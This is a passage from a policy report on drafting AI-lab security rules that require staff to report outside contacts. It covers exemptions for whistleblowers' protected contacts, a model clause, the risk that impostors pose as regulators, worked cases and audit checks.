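The federal government has long experience with such notices because Congress bars agencies from spending money to enforce a non-disclosure agreement that lacks one. The wording, reproduced by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, preserves employees' rights concerning communications with Congress and reports to an inspector general. Wagner (2026) reported, however, that the National Security Agency's own template lacked it. Two specialists discovered the omission when they opened their own paperwork during interviews with the inspector general's staff, and the agency agreed to fix it. The episode does not show whether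 the notice changes anyone's behaviour, but a lab should not assume that staff have seen an exemption just because its policy requires one.

Even employees who know their rights may not trust them. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory dismissal improved workplace safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. They measured safety, not the number of reports, but an exemption clause may well depend on penalties in a similar way. An engineer has little reason to rely on a clause that exempts a call from reporting if managers who punish people for such calls keep their jobs.

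A rule without an exemption therefore probably deters some employees from speaking, and a prominent exemption probably reduces that effect. It is much less certain whether the exemption could make staff more willing to speak than they would be with no rule.

### A test a lab could run

A lab could test whether reporting duties deter employees from speaking by showing different rules to randomly chosen groups of employees. Everyone would read the same story about an engineer at a fictional company who believes that her employer has given a regulator false test results. One group would then read a security policy with no contact-reporting duty. Another would read a policy requiring staff to report all outside contacts, and a third would read the same policy with an exemption for protected contacts in its opening paragraph. Each employee would answer yes or no to the question, "In her position,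 would you contact the regulator within the next month?"

Comparing the two policies that contain the duty would show how much the exemption helps. Comparing the policy with the exemption to the one without the duty would show whether the exemption removes the deterrent effect, or even makes people more willing to speak.

To detect a difference between two groups, the lab needs roughly this many answers in each:

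n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who answer yes in the two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the test a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If 50% of employees would contact the regulator under one policy and 40% under the other, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group.

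Comparing all three groups with one another makes a false positive more likely. If the lab corrects for this by dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons, it needs about 513 people in each group, or 1,539 in total. If only 60% of staff respond, it would have to invite about 2,565.

A smaller lab might not have that many employees. With 150 answers in each of two groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the wording does not matter. Several labs could run the same test and combine their results. Alternatively, each employee could answer under both policies, in random order. If 15% became less willing under the stricter policy and 5% became more willing, about 155 people would be enough to detect the ten-point difference. But people who see both versions can guess what the lab is testing and may answer accordingly.

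The test should also measure whether the rule still serves its security purpose. The lab could describe a stranger who offers a researcher a paid consulting call, and ask staff whether she should report him. If the exemption made staff more willing to contact a regulator but much less likely to report the stranger, the lab would need to reconsider the exemption's wording. The lab could also check whether staff understood the exemption by asking if the engineer must report her call to the regulator.

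The lab should not collect the answers itself, because it would learn which employees are willing to go to a regulator. An outside research group could run the survey without recording names and give the lab only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. At the end, the researchers should tell all participants that the policies were fictional and that they are free to contact the authorities. Otherwise the study might discourage those who read the strictest version from doing so.

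People may overstate their courage when answering a hypothetical question. If they do so equally under every policy, the difference between groups is still informative, although the percentages are not. The research group could add a small test of behaviour by offering every participant a link to independent legal advice and counting how many in each group opened it, without recording who they were.

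## Writing and running a rule that leaves protected contacts out

A contact log is less likely to expose a whistleblower if it never includes her protected contacts. The drafter should therefore decide what employees must report before deciding who may read the reports.

### What triggers a report

The broadest rule covers every contact with an outsider. It gives the security team the most reports to compare, but probably more than anyone will read. If 2,000 employees each had three reportable contacts a week, the lab would collect 312,000 entries a year. Reading them at a minute each would take 5,200 hours, or roughly three people's full-time work. Even a rule limited to the media takes effort to run. When American intelligence agencies had to start tracking their media contacts in 2014, the CIA's press office expected to need time, planning across several offices, and more resources, especially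 for IT (*Intelligence Community Directive 119*, 2014).

A narrower rule covers only foreign contacts. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose one for AI labs in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft they developed with lab security staff. They would give every position one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the third level and above would agree to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth and above would also give notice of travel. No lab is known to have adopted these terms.

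A lab that required staff to report foreign contacts would have to define "foreign contact" carefully, since many of its researchers have parents and friends abroad. The government had to clarify its own rule for clearance holders. According to *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, an exchange of personal information with a foreign national now counts only if it meets all three parts of a test. The lab's rule would also miss a recruiter who pretends to be American, and would cover an official from the European Commission's AI Office unless the lab exempted him.

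The third option is to require a report only when an approach shows signs of manipulation, such as payment, secrecy or a request for confidential information. This produces the fewest reports and targets the behaviour that worries the security team. But officials do some of the same things. The SEC pays whistleblowers, investigators ask witnesses to keep inquiries confidential, and regulators request internal documents. The rule therefore still needs an exemption that overrides the list of warning signs. Secrecy is the weakest sign because journalists and lawyers ask for it too, so a drafter could leave it off the list.

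For most staff, warning signs are probably the best trigger for a report. A lab could also require the few people with access to model weights to report continuing foreign ties. In both cases, the form should cover the approach but not the employee's response. The security team needs to know that a stranger offered a researcher $500 for a phone call, but it can warn her colleagues without knowing whether she replied.

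### Journalists and lawmakers

ODNI's *Media Contacts*, the directive the CIA was preparing for, shows how strict a media rule can be. Intelligence employees need authorisation before they talk to the media about intelligence matters. They must report even unplanned contact to their agency's public affairs office and refer the reporter there. Twice a year, each agency reports who was authorised, on what subjects, and which substantive conversations were unplanned. An employee who breaks the rule can lose her clearance or her job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Directive Bars Unauthorized Contacts with News Media* (2014) pointed out that the ban does not distinguish between classified and unclassified matters.

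The directive describes the channels open to whistleblowers but does not exempt protected contacts from the reporting duty. A lab that copied it would adopt both a consent clause and a notice clause, and might wrongly assume that a paragraph about the ethics hotline offset those clauses.

A private lab in the United States can usually require employees to report contacts with the press, but a log of those contacts would expose sources, and in Europe the law protects some of the contacts. A reasonable compromise is to treat journalists like any other outsiders. Employees would report a journalist who offers money or asks for model weights, but not one who asks whether the lab rushed its safety tests.

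The rule should exempt contact with lawmakers and their staff entirely. Whether the law protects a call to a senator can depend on the lab's federal contracts and whether it is publicly traded, which an employee can hardly be expected to research before calling. The exemption adds little security risk, because an employee can check an aide's identity by calling the legislator's office.

### Comparing exemption clauses

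The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 (*112th Congress Public Law 199*) made permanent a requirement that US federal agencies include standard exemption wording in their non-disclosure agreements. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), agencies may not implement or enforce a non-disclosure policy, form or agreement unless it states that its terms "are consistent with and do not supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" employees' existing rights and duties. These rights and duties relate to classified information, communications to Congress, reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel (the agency that protects federal whistleblowers), and any other whistleblower protection.

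Agencies often left the statement out. The Office of Special Counsel had obtained 33 corrective actions over violations by January 2017, according to its paper *OSC's Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law* (2017). The office explained that without the statement, employees may wrongly believe that an agreement cancels their rights. The ATF, the federal agency for firearms and explosives, advises its managers to add the statement to any email that contains a non-disclosure term.

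The statement would work less well at a lab, because it preserves whatever rights the employee already has and she must know what those are. Federal employees have one main whistleblower statute, but the engineer who knows about the false test results would have to work through several. The statement also does not address whether an employee must tell her employer about a contact. If California's ban on rules that "prevent" disclosure allows a lab to require a report afterwards, a promise to leave existing rights unaltered would not remove that requirement.

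Federal contractors are subject to a different clause, FAR 52.203-19, which is part of the government's purchasing rules. *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), the text of that clause, bars a contractor from requiring employees or subcontractors to sign or comply with confidentiality terms "prohibiting or otherwise restricting" reports of waste, fraud or abuse. The contractor must tell current staff that any older restrictions of this kind no longer apply, and must include the substance of the clause in its subcontracts. If the government finds that the contractor has not complied, it may not spend appropriated funds on the contract.

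That duty to tell staff about older agreements is worth copying, because a new exemption helps little if an employee believes the restrictions in the contract she signed three years ago still apply. The rest of the clause is too narrow to use as a model. It covers only reports about the performance of a government contract, and only those made to federal investigators authorised to receive them. It also applies only to non-disclosure statements that employees must sign, so it might not cover a contact-reporting rule in an unsigned handbook, although it could if employees had to sign an annual acknowledgement of the rule.

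| Wording | Reports it covers | Recipients | Notice to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statement, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) | Whatever existing law protects | Congress, inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel, others the law protects | Not mentioned |
| FAR 52.203-19 | Waste, fraud or abuse under a government contract | Authorised federal investigators | Not mentioned, but arguably a restriction |
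| KBR's form after its SEC settlement | Possible violations of federal law | Federal agencies, Congress | Not required after a report |
| OpenAI's 2026 policy | Misconduct and safety concerns | Authorities at every level, Congress | Not required "in advance" |

A recent federal proposal shows another way an exemption can fail. The Office of Personnel Management's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) introduced a draft agreement that agencies could choose to use for all staff. The office said the agreement would expressly preserve protected disclosures. But Maurer (2026) reported in *White House Proposes Governmentwide NDA for Federal Workers* that signatories would also promise to tell their agency if they learned that someone else had disclosed confidential information. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) asked the office to withdraw the draft, arguing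 that lawful disclosures are not leaks. A colleague who sees an email to a reporter or an official usually can't tell whether it is a lawful disclosure or a leak, so a lab's exemption also has to cover reports about other people's contacts.

### Who receives the reports

Contact reports should go to a small counterintelligence team, not to the employee's manager. The team should not try to verify a possible protected contact the way the security officer at the University of Central Florida verifies adverse information, because it would have to ask the employee about the contact.

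Insider-threat programmes usually share information more widely. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a lab's programme coordinate information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. Sharing information helps the lab notice that an employee with debts has also met a recruiter, but it also lets the people who decide her pay or defend the company in court learn whom she has met.

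The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for federal agencies, recommends that whistleblower-protection, privacy and civil-liberties officials help design an agency's insider-threat programme. A lab could go further and have one such official, answerable to the board, screen reports before the security team sees them. The official would remove any protected contact that an employee had reported by mistake. Screening would slightly delay urgent reports, so the lab would need someone on call to do it.

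### Who may search the log, and for how long

Counterintelligence staff mostly need to search contact reports for particular outsiders. If one researcher reports a suspicious consultant, they should be able to find out who else has heard from him. Leak investigators want to start with the employees who opened a document and look up their contacts. The rule should bar that search because it can narrow forty readers to a shortlist.

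In 2012 the Food and Drug Administration was under investigation for allegedly monitoring employees' communications, according to Nextgov's *OSC sends a stern warning about reading employees’ emails* (2012). *Agency Monitoring Policies and Confidential Whistleblower Disclosures*, a memo by the head of the Office of Special Counsel, Lerner (2012), warned federal agencies that monitoring designed to target protected disclosures was "highly problematic". The memo does not bind private labs. A leak investigator may sincerely be looking for a spy, but the search would uncover the same names whatever its purpose.

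Barring leak investigators from the contact records can make espionage harder to detect, because a leak can be the first sign of it. When investigators have specific evidence of foreign involvement, the lab could let an outside lawyer search the records for them and tell them only about entries that support that suspicion. The system should record every search, including who asked for it and why. Nobody should be able to authorise a search if a disclosure might concern their own conduct.

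Recruitment can take months, so deleting reports after a few weeks would defeat their purpose. It seems reasonable to start by keeping reports that lead nowhere for twelve months, and to keep those in an open espionage case longer. Reports should also stay out of personnel files. The Office of Personnel Management plans to keep signed copies of its agreement in a folder that follows each employee from agency to agency, which would be a bad way to store a list of the people an employee has met.

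Deleting an entry can harm a whistleblower, who may need it to prove when the company learned of her call. The lab must also keep records relevant to a lawsuit or investigation it expects. The screening official should therefore send any mistaken report of a protected contact to an outside lawyer, who can seal it where the lab cannot search it.

### What happens to someone who did not report

Small mistakes can have serious consequences for clearance holders. According to the same account of SEAD 3's thresholds, an appeal board in 2024 upheld the denial of a clearance partly because the applicant's reports to a former employer did not satisfy his duty to report to the new one. A lab has less reason to be so strict. An employee who has already accepted a recruiter's money is likely to hide it if they expect to be fired for reporting it late.

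The lab could respond to a first omission with a reminder and reserve dismissal for people who knowingly conceal a bribe, a threat or a request for secrets. It should never punish an employee for leaving out a contact that she reasonably believed was protected. Someone outside the security team and the employee's chain of command should review any proposed dismissal and compare it with how the lab treated others who failed to report.

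The lab also needs to decide in advance what to do about staff who refuse to sign an acknowledgement of the rule. The Office of Personnel Management asked the public the same question about its own draft. If an employee refuses because the exemption is unclear, the lab should fix the wording before considering discipline.

### A model clause

A lab could adapt the following wording, which reflects these choices. No court has tested it, and a lawyer would need to check it for each place where the lab has staff.

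> 1. Tell the counterintelligence team as soon as you can if someone outside the company offers you money or a favour for confidential information, asks you for model weights, passwords or security details, threatens you, or turns out to have used a false identity. Describe the approach. You do not have to say whether you replied.
>
> 2. Do not report protected contacts. These are communications, including a first question, with a government agency, a legislator or their staff; a lawyer advising you; the company's confidential reporting line; or anyone else if you reasonably believe the law protects the communication. Work you do on the company's behalf is not a protected contact.
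>
> 3. You do not need permission for a protected contact. You do not have to tell the company about your own or a colleague's, before or after it happens.
>
> 4. Company questions about outside contacts do not cover protected contacts, even if the questions do not say so. You may leave protected contacts out of your answer or decline to answer. The company will not treat either choice as dishonesty or a failure to cooperate.
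>
> 5. Communication with an impostor is not a protected contact. If you are unsure about someone, you may ask the independent adviser to check. The adviser will not tell the company who asked. If you report an impostor after finding out, the company will not punish you for having believed them.
>
> 6. Paragraphs 2 to 5 override any conflicting company rule.

Paragraph 4 excludes protected contacts from the question, so the engineer can truthfully answer "none". A right to refuse would not be enough on its own, because refusing would draw attention. The exclusion makes the answers less useful to investigators, who can no longer take "none" to mean that she has spoken to nobody.

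The clause exempts protected contacts from the rule's provisions on permission, notice and questions. It does not allow anyone to reveal trade secrets, and the law still determines what an employee may disclose and to whom. In some places, particularly on state legislators, the clause goes further than American law requires, so that an employee doesn't have to work out her exact legal position before she makes a call.

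### The impostor objection

A security officer could object that a foreign agent can learn from the exemption whom to impersonate. If employees never have to report a call from a regulator, the agent will claim to be a regulator. He can even quote the clause to a researcher and correctly tell her, as a real investigator might, that she need not mention a protected contact to her employer.

The threat is plausible. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), a paper from an American association for intelligence professionals, described organisations that develop advanced AI as aggressively targeted for their intellectual property, with efforts aimed at employees, contractors and others. A researcher who thinks she is helping the government may give an impostor material she would never sell. She may also lose her immunity from trade-secret claims, because the impostor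 is neither an official nor a lawyer, and she might have to argue that she should keep it because her mistake was honest.

The exemption also weakens the security team's ability to compare reports. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an impostor approaches five employees who decide independently whether to report him. If each would do so with probability 0.5 under a rule that covers everyone, but only 0.1 under a rule with an exemption, the chance that the lab hears of him falls from 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

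Now suppose the lab offers independent checking. Each employee uses it with probability 0.4, and when used it exposes the impostor nine times in ten, so it catches him with probability 0.36 per employee. The probability that he escapes notice by any one employee is then 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576.

| Rule | Chance the lab learns of him if he approaches one employee | If he approaches five |
|---|---|---|
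| Report every contact | 50% | 97% |
| Exempt protected contacts | 10% | 41% |
| Exempt them and offer independent checking | 42% | 94% |

Checking recovers most of the loss in this example, but only if people use it. The figures for five employees are also too optimistic if the same story convinces all of them. The 50% for the broad rule may be too high, because an employee who believes she is secretly helping a regulator has a strong reason not to report the contact, even if the rule requires it.

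A lab can narrow the gap by letting employees report the suspicious features of an approach without identifying the contact. A researcher could report through an anonymous channel that a man claiming to be an official had asked for passwords and offered cash. The security team could then warn everyone about the method. But it could not easily connect her report to other approaches by the same man, because she would have left out his name, phone number and email address. If she included them and he really was an official, the lab would learn which agency was investigating it.

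The employee can verify that an investigator is real by calling the agency through a number on its official website, never one that the caller gives her. This takes very little effort, but it depends on her doing it, and an agency may be reluctant to discuss a confidential inquiry. An independent lawyer can make the call for her and tell the lab only if the investigator is an impostor, passing on the impostor's details but not her name.

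The lawyer must represent the employee, not the company, even if the company pays. An ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints confidentially, may be more approachable but offers weaker legal protection. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for communications with a company's ombudsman, so a court might order an ombudsman to reveal what an employee said. Either adviser would add cost and delay, and would hold records that a spy or a hostile manager might want.

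Ganz and Koch describe two services from the AI Whistleblower Initiative that a lab could mention in its training. The Contact Hub lists specialised lawyers, some of whom work for free. Third Opinion lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The service might help the engineer decide whether her concern is serious, but it isn't designed to establish who has contacted her.

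The lab can also limit what a deceived employee could hand over. Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring two authorised people for critical operations on the most sensitive models, and physically limiting bandwidth so that no one can copy the weights out quickly. These controls work whether the impostor claims to be a regulator or a recruiter. They are expensive and slow down research, and they would not stop a researcher from explaining a training method from memory.

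None of these measures closes the gap completely. An agent with access to a real official's email account might pass a careless check, and some employees will not check at all. But the lab has little choice about contacts with regulators, because requiring employees to report genuine ones could break the law. It has more freedom with American journalists and safety groups, which is one reason the model clause still requires a report when they show a warning sign.

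### Four cases

An SEC staff member emails the engineer to ask about the lab's statements to investors. Under the model clause, she can reply without asking permission or telling anyone, and she can first confirm the sender's identity with the SEC. If the email is a formal request addressed to the company, she can pass it to the legal department and still talk to the SEC on her own behalf. If it arrives in her work account, the lab's filters may scan it for malware, but security staff should not read such emails to find out who is talking to the agency. She would still be safer using a personal account and device.

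At a conference, a state legislator's aide asks a researcher what she thinks of an AI bill and whether her lab tests its models properly. The researcher does not have to report the conversation, even if she only gave her opinion of the bill. Neither does a colleague who overheard it. If she works on the lab's policy team and was there to argue the lab's position, the lab can ask her to record that meeting, and lobbying law may require the lab to do so. But the lab cannot use this as a reason to ask what she told the aide privately.

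In a harder case, the reporter privately messages an engineer on Signal to ask whether managers ignored a failed safety test. The message has none of the warning signs, so she does not have to report it. If he then offers her money for the test results, she has to report the offer and his account name, but not whether she answered his first question. An engineer in Dublin may leave out the whole exchange if she reasonably believes that EU law protects it. In the United States, the lab could still discipline an engineer who gave him trade secrets, because the clause exempts her from reporting but not from confidentiality. The lab might miss a recruiter who begins with harmless questions and never writes anything suspicious.

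An impostor tells a researcher that he works for the California Attorney General. He asks her to upload the lab's evaluation results to a private website and warns her not to call his office because the investigation is secret. She asks the independent adviser, who finds that nobody by that name works there. The contact was never protected, so paragraph 1 now requires her to report it. She gives the security team his messages and the website's address. She does not have to explain what she had hoped to tell the Attorney General, and she may remove any mention of it from the messages.

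If she has already uploaded the results, the promise in paragraph 5 matters most, because the lab needs to know quickly what it has lost, and she is more likely to tell it if she will not be punished for believing him. If she never checks, the clause will not expose him, and the lab has to rely on its technical controls.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Someone outside the security team should audit the rule at least once a year and report to the board. Federal agencies already accept similar outside reviews from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which assesses their programmes against 26 minimum standards. A lab's auditor would need different questions, because a programme can meet every security standard and still frighten whistleblowers. In 2018 the Office of Special Counsel advised agencies on that risk, according to POGO's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing,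 Agency Warns*.

| Sign of failure | How the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Staff report protected contacts anyway | Has the screening official count them, without giving names, and compares the totals each quarter |
| Staff ignore real recruiters | Sends a sample of employees a staged consulting offer and counts the reports |
| Investigators use the log to find sources | Compares the dates of searches with those of news stories and letters from agencies |
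| The lab keeps entries too long | Looks for expired entries in the log, its backups and copied spreadsheets |
| Staff misunderstand the exemption | Runs an anonymous quiz asking whether they must report a call from a regulator |
| Managers punish critics for not reporting | Compares everyone who broke the rule with those whom the lab disciplined |

The staged offer should never involve a fake regulator, journalist or lawyer. That would teach employees to distrust the people they may need, and impersonating an official can be a crime.

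The auditor should also read everything that employees see about the rule, not just the official policy. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, complained about Energy Department posters that urged staff to report signs of an insider threat. The posters did not explain that staff still had their whistleblower rights, and the Office of Special Counsel had them taken down. At a lab, the equivalent might be a slide, a chatbot's answer or a questionnaire that predates the exemption.

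For the last check in the table, a small calculation can show whether a pattern deserves attention. Suppose 40 employees failed to report an approach, and five of them had previously raised safety concerns. The lab disciplined four of the 40, and three of those four were among the five. If the lab had chosen four people at random, the probability of picking at least three of the five would be:

[C(5,3) × C(35,1) + C(5,4)] / C(40,4) = 355 / 91,390 ≈ 0.4%

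Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Such a low figure does not prove retaliation, because the three may have concealed more serious approaches than the others did. The auditor would have to read the case files to find out. She should read them on the lab's premises and take no copies, so that the audit does not create a second list of who has spoken to whom.
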